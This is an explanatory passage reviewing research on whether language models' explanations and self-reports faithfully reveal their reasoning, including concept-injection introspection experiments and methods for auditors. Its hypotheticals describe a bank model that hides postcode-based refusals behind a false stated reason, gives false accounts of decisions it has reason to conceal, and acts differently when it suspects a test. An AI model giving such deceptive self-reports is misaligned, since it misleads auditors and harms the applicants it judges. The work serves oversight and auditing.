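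The large gains from chains of thought may overstate how much they reveal about a particular model. In one example, the predictor had to forecast the answer to "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?" The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. This strongly suggests that the model will find no answer in the passage, but it is a fact about the passage, not the model. Hong and Roth checked for this by giving the predictor one model's reasoning and asking it to forecast another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by 18.2 points on average for the other two models. So about three quarters of the gain came from information that was equally useful for predicting a different model.

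### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from untrained models' explanations, while Mayne and colleagues found a benefit for every model. The type of task probably explains much of this difference. In a prediction about heart disease, the possible causes are about a dozen listed features. The model's explanation normally identifies some as important, and the changed question alters one or two of these features. In the randomNum case, the cause was the names of two parameters, and a model that had detected their influence would probably not have made the mistake. CHIVE also selects behaviour that surprised the investigator, which ordinary reasoning is therefore less likely to explain.

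The choice of changed question also affects results within a single study. When Mayne and colleagues used cases that differed from the original in more features, the normalised gain fell steadily. In Hong and Roth's study with people, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% on questions that reversed an assumption to 82% on questions that replaced a word like "all" with "some". An explanation can improve accuracy only slightly when nearly everyone is already right, or when it doesn't cover the condition that changed.

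Stronger predictors have less room to improve. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, Qwen3-32B predicted correctly 65% of the time without explanations and gained 11.9 percentage points with them, while Gemini 3 Flash started at 79% and gained 4.8. The difference is smaller but still present when the gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement, at 34% and 23%. A published gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the predictor. Predictor strength can't fully account for the differences, since the human participants started at 61% and gained almost nothing.

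The studies also differ on which kind of rationale is best. For questions about Wikipedia passages, chains of thought were far more useful than short justifications, and the longer text had the advantage of containing more facts about the passage. For the Qwen 3 models in the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations were more useful than chains of thought. The chains of thought were more than five times as long as the explanations, and a predictor may have had trouble finding the relevant part.

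### Wrong accounts that predict well

Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and ignores debts, but explains each refusal by saying that the applicant's debts are too high. Suppose also that in 90% of the test applications, applicants have high debts if and only if they live in one of those postcodes. A predictor who believes the explanation will be right 90% of the time. If they were right 70% of the time without it, the normalised gain is 0.20 / 0.30, or 67%. The false explanation therefore produces a far higher gain than any of the 18 models achieved with their real explanations.

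Only the remaining 10% of applications can expose it, because those are the only ones where debts and postcode point to different answers. Mayne and colleagues take test cases from real data, which preserves such correlations and so makes the revealing cases rare. A tester could produce as many of them as needed by changing one feature at a time, but Mayne and colleagues criticise that method because it can create cases that don't occur in reality, such as an executive on an entry-level salary, and a model may treat those oddly. A reasonable compromise is to search the real data for cases in which the stated cause and its most plausible rival point to different answers, and to report the gain on those cases separately.

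An honest explanation can also score badly. GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily in a dilemma whose two outcomes were equivalent. If that was true, the explanation could not have helped anyone predict the model's next choice. Checking it would require asking the model the same question many times to see whether its answers varied.

Accurate predictions of a model's answers don't show how the model reaches them, since subtraction and a memorised table can produce the same answers. This may not matter to a loan applicant who wants to know what would get her approved. It matters to an engineer who plans to change the model, or to anyone who expects it to receive problems the table doesn't cover.

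Averages can hide the cases an auditor cares about most. A model could explain thousands of routine decisions accurately and give a false account of the few it had reason to conceal, and its normalised gain would hardly change. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no obvious reason to misrepresent themselves, and they leave open how their results relate to models that have such a reason.

Karvonen and colleagues add that people who can edit a prompt themselves can run the model to see the effect, so they don't need an explanation to predict it. They treat their test as a proxy for questions that editing the prompt can't cleanly settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

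## What a model's self-report adds to an outside observer's guess

Suppose an auditor asks the bank's language model why it refused an applicant who had missed a payment, and it replies, "Because of the missed payment." A loan officer who had seen only the application would probably have guessed the same. The reply may be true, but the model, like the loan officer, could have based it on general knowledge of why banks refuse loans. The most important comparison for a self-report is therefore with an explanation that any well-informed outsider could have written. This is a demanding comparison, because in the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations taken from another model gave predictors most of the benefit of a model's own.

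### People's reasons and observers' guesses

Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

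Nisbett and Wilson investigated where such reasons come from by comparing them with observers' guesses. In one study, students read a file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre and rated her intelligence, likeability and other qualities. The researchers varied details of the file between students, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and measured how much each detail changed the ratings. The students then said how much each detail had influenced them, and observers who hadn't read the file said how much it would influence someone. The students were accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence but not their other ratings, and their answers were nearly identical to the observers'. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments with shared theories about what influences people, and are right when the theory happens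 to be right.

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made the main criticism in 1978. The original researchers had measured each influence as a difference between groups, but each student had read only one version of the file. A student who read about the spilled coffee could not know how she would have rated the same woman without that detail. Agreement with observers also does not prove that the students lacked any inner access, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways.

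Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided the difficulty about groups by secretly changing the outcome of a person's choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once on only 13% of these trials, or at most 26% counting suspicions they mentioned later. On the other trials, they defended a choice they hadn't made, with about as much confidence and detail as they gave for their real choices. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman they had originally chosen wore none.

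The earrings can't have caused that choice. The participant must have found the reason in the photograph, where any observer could have found it too. Confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that a stated reason is true, though this doesn't mean that people's reasons for their real choices are false.

### Two models trained on the same record

Researchers can train one model on a record of another's behaviour, whereas a person rarely has a full record of anyone else's. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, what would be the second character of Llama 3.1 70B's output if someone asked it to continue "Near the summits of Mount"? If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

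The researchers trained Llama on 30,000 questions like this about itself. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama, with Llama's real behaviour as the correct answers. They tested both on new kinds of prompt without letting them write out any reasoning. They also swapped the roles. If the models had relied only on the record, neither should have had a consistent advantage in predicting itself.

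| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Properties of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether hints or follow-up questions sway Llama | 74.5% | 76.5% |

On short answers, each model predicted itself better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was more capable than Llama. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. Further training on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed the behaviour of a GPT-4o already trained to predict itself. Without any new training questions about itself, it correctly predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time, while its predictions matched its old behaviour only 21.7% of the time.

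The advantage disappeared when models had to predict whether a hint, or a user asking "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Models also did no better than someone who always gave the most common answer when predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model silently works out its output and then reads off the property. This would explain the failures, since a model can't work out a whole story before writing its first word. It would also make the advantage narrow, because predicting an output this way wouldn't reveal how the model produced it. Similarly, someone can find the second letter of her answer to a quiz question by answering it in her head, without learning how she remembered the answer.

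An outsider may also guess badly just because it is a very different model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore included close relatives among the 21 open models it compared, such as copies that differed only in their random seed. Each model read pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, and answered questions about which was better English. The researchers also measured each model's preference directly, as log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), the difference between the log-probabilities it gave the two sentences.

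How well one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were. Being the same model gave no extra advantage, although it should have if models could consult their own probabilities. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

This test is hard to pass, even for a model with some access to its own probabilities. Suppose a model's answers reflect those probabilities plus random noise, and correlate with them at 0.25, the highest value in the grammar experiment. If a relative's probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.9, the model's answers will correlate with the relative's probabilities at about 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.23. The similarity between the two models accounts for the whole difference, so the model would show no extra advantage in reporting its own probabilities. But the real models matched their own probabilities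 slightly less well than the trend across other models implied, which noisy access wouldn't explain.

The two studies are compatible. Song and colleagues gave their models no special training, and the models in *Looking Inward* also predicted themselves poorly before training.

### Definitions of introspection

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). By their definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. In one of their examples, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and inferred from it whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, was high or low.

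In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Philosophers call such an advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise without observing their own behaviour.

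A comparison between a model's self-report and an outside observer's guess has to limit the observer's time and resources. Researchers can record every activation in an open model, so an outsider with enough time could match any self-report.

Song and colleagues repeated the elephant test with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when asked for a factual one, a low temperature, whatever the real setting. Their judgments of their own temperature were no more accurate than chance, or than other models' judgments from the same sentence.

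### Injecting a concept

Instead of comparing predictions, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changes a model's internal state and asks the model about it. To find the activation pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a direction v, which Lindsey then added to the activations h at one layer while the model worked on an unrelated prompt:

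h′ = h + αv

Here α is the injection strength. In the prompt, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts", and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength. A success required it to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A correct report therefore favours an injection over no injection by at least 0.20 / 0.03, or about 7 to 1.

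That ratio doesn't show how the model detects the injection, so Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. Injection didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against the idea that it makes the model say yes to everything. The model might also claim a detection as an excuse to talk about the concept, so another prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded 18% of the time. Random directions had to be much stronger than concept directions to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100.

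In another experiment, similar to the one with the swapped photographs, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. An outsider sees the same conversation in both cases up to the model's answer, so only the activations can account for the different answers.

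Lindsey defines an introspective report as one that is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and does not rely on the model reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state, not just from a tendency to say the injected word. The experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

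In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and identification separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

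Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, the name may have a different source from the detection. An injection makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, so the model may start writing about it before identifying it. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's response, while right ones appeared after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, with a real signal that something unusual has happened and an invented story about what it was.

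*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence against this view. Lederman and Mahowald describe it as finding that information identifying the injected concept from a list persists after the injection stops. They reply that an injection can have lasting effects that the model does not recognise.

The detections need careful controls, because at many layers an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had. Even at a layer and strength without this problem, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It detected injections in itself more often than it did either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

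Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect injections (altered activations) or just notice that something is odd. In Lindsey's design, the only unusual trials are those with an injection, so "yes" could mean only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection but an odd prompt, in which the user told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

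The researchers couldn't run this control on the Claude models Lindsey tested, and they acknowledge that a model could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. But the control does show that a report of an injected thought can rule out an ordinary trial without ruling out a strange prompt.

Singh and colleagues also found that an outsider could match some earlier self-reports by looking only at the input. In one experiment, models received false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and learned to predict a measure of how strongly they held to their prior knowledge. With three possible answers, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A simple classifier was right 57% of the time using only the embeddings of words like "France" and "Rome".

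*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detections to a circuit inside a model. Features in the model's late layers normally favour the answer "No", and an injected concept activates earlier features that suppress them. This circuit develops during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The finding is consistent with a detector of anomalies and hard to explain by a general tendency to say yes.

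Whether such a detector counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Its reports could be accurate and could depend on information an outsider lacks, but the rule wouldn't monitor the model's states in any richer sense. They therefore regard such privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. Like Lindsey, they also require a representation of the model's other representations.

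### Training models to describe themselves

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess from common sense. They used 100 characters, each choosing between things of one type, and gave each character random weights for five attributes. Macbeth, for example, might want a flat with low ceilings. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. They compared the answers with weights estimated from new choices the models made.

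| Source of the reported weights | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, from a 2025 study by Adam Morris and colleagues. People therefore seem to know more about some of their decisions than Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest.

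The original model is a weak outside observer because it never saw the choices. A second model trained on the same choices, as in *Looking Inward*, would be a fairer comparison. The "actual" weights are also an outsider's estimate, calculated from 50 of the model's choices for each character, so anyone who can observe that many choices doesn't need the model's report. The experiment rules out common sense as the source of the reports, but as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, learning the preferences may also have taught the models to state them without introspection.

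Training on accurate reports also improved how well the models reported preferences they already had, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. But these preferences weren't random, so another model might have guessed many of them.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared models' predictions about themselves with those of other models trained on the same task. In one task, the models predicted whether removing a hint from a question would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. This matters because models often leave hints out of their rationales. After training, Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 83.4% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B's predictions about Qwen were right 58.1% of the time. When the task was to predict the effect of changing Qwen's activations, the figures were 64.0% and 54.1%. Without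 training, Qwen scored below 10% on both tasks.

The result for hints is better than the one in *Looking Inward*, where Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would be swayed. The outside observer in that paper was GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, so the size of the advantage may depend on which observer is used.

For feature labels, an explainer's similarity to the model it explained mattered more than whether it was the same model. A judge model compared new labels for Llama 3.1 8B's features with existing ones and gave the model's own labels 76.2 out of 100. Labels from its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, and those from Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a way to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format. Some of the outside models' disadvantage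 therefore came from the difference in activation formats. Even the "self" in these experiments was a copy trained to explain the original model, so the two were very similar but not identical.

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues, who trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour, do not make this claim.

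### True reports and introspective reports

A self-report can be true and a good explanation even if an outsider could have written it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan applicant because of a missed payment, and its report gives that reason. The report tells her the true reason and rules out her debt and her postcode. She can act on it whether it came from introspection or a guess. A loan officer who had already guessed the reason learns much less from the report.

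A report can also be inaccurate even when it comes from a real internal state. When Qwen reports detecting an injected thought about apples but the injected concept was "volcanoes", the detection may come from a real disturbance in its activations, but the report names the wrong concept.

An auditor has to compare the stated cause with other possible causes to judge whether a report is true, for example by changing the application and running the model again. She has to compare the model's reports with an outsider's guesses to judge whether they are introspective, and the useful cases are those where the outsider is wrong. Suppose the model refuses loans to 100 people, 80 for reasons a loan officer would guess and 20 because of their postcodes. If it always repeats the loan officer's guess, 80% of its reports will be true, but none will reveal that it uses postcodes. If it instead names the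 postcode in 15 of those 20 cases and in 2 of the other 80, a report naming the postcode has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.025, or 30, and no outsider's guess could have provided that evidence.

The same reasoning applies when a bank's model is asked whether it would ever refuse someone because of her postcode. Most people would expect it to answer "no", whatever it actually does. If it says "no" 95% of the time when it uses postcodes and 99% of the time when it doesn't, a "no" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 in favour of the model not using them. A "yes" would favour the model using them by 5 to 1.
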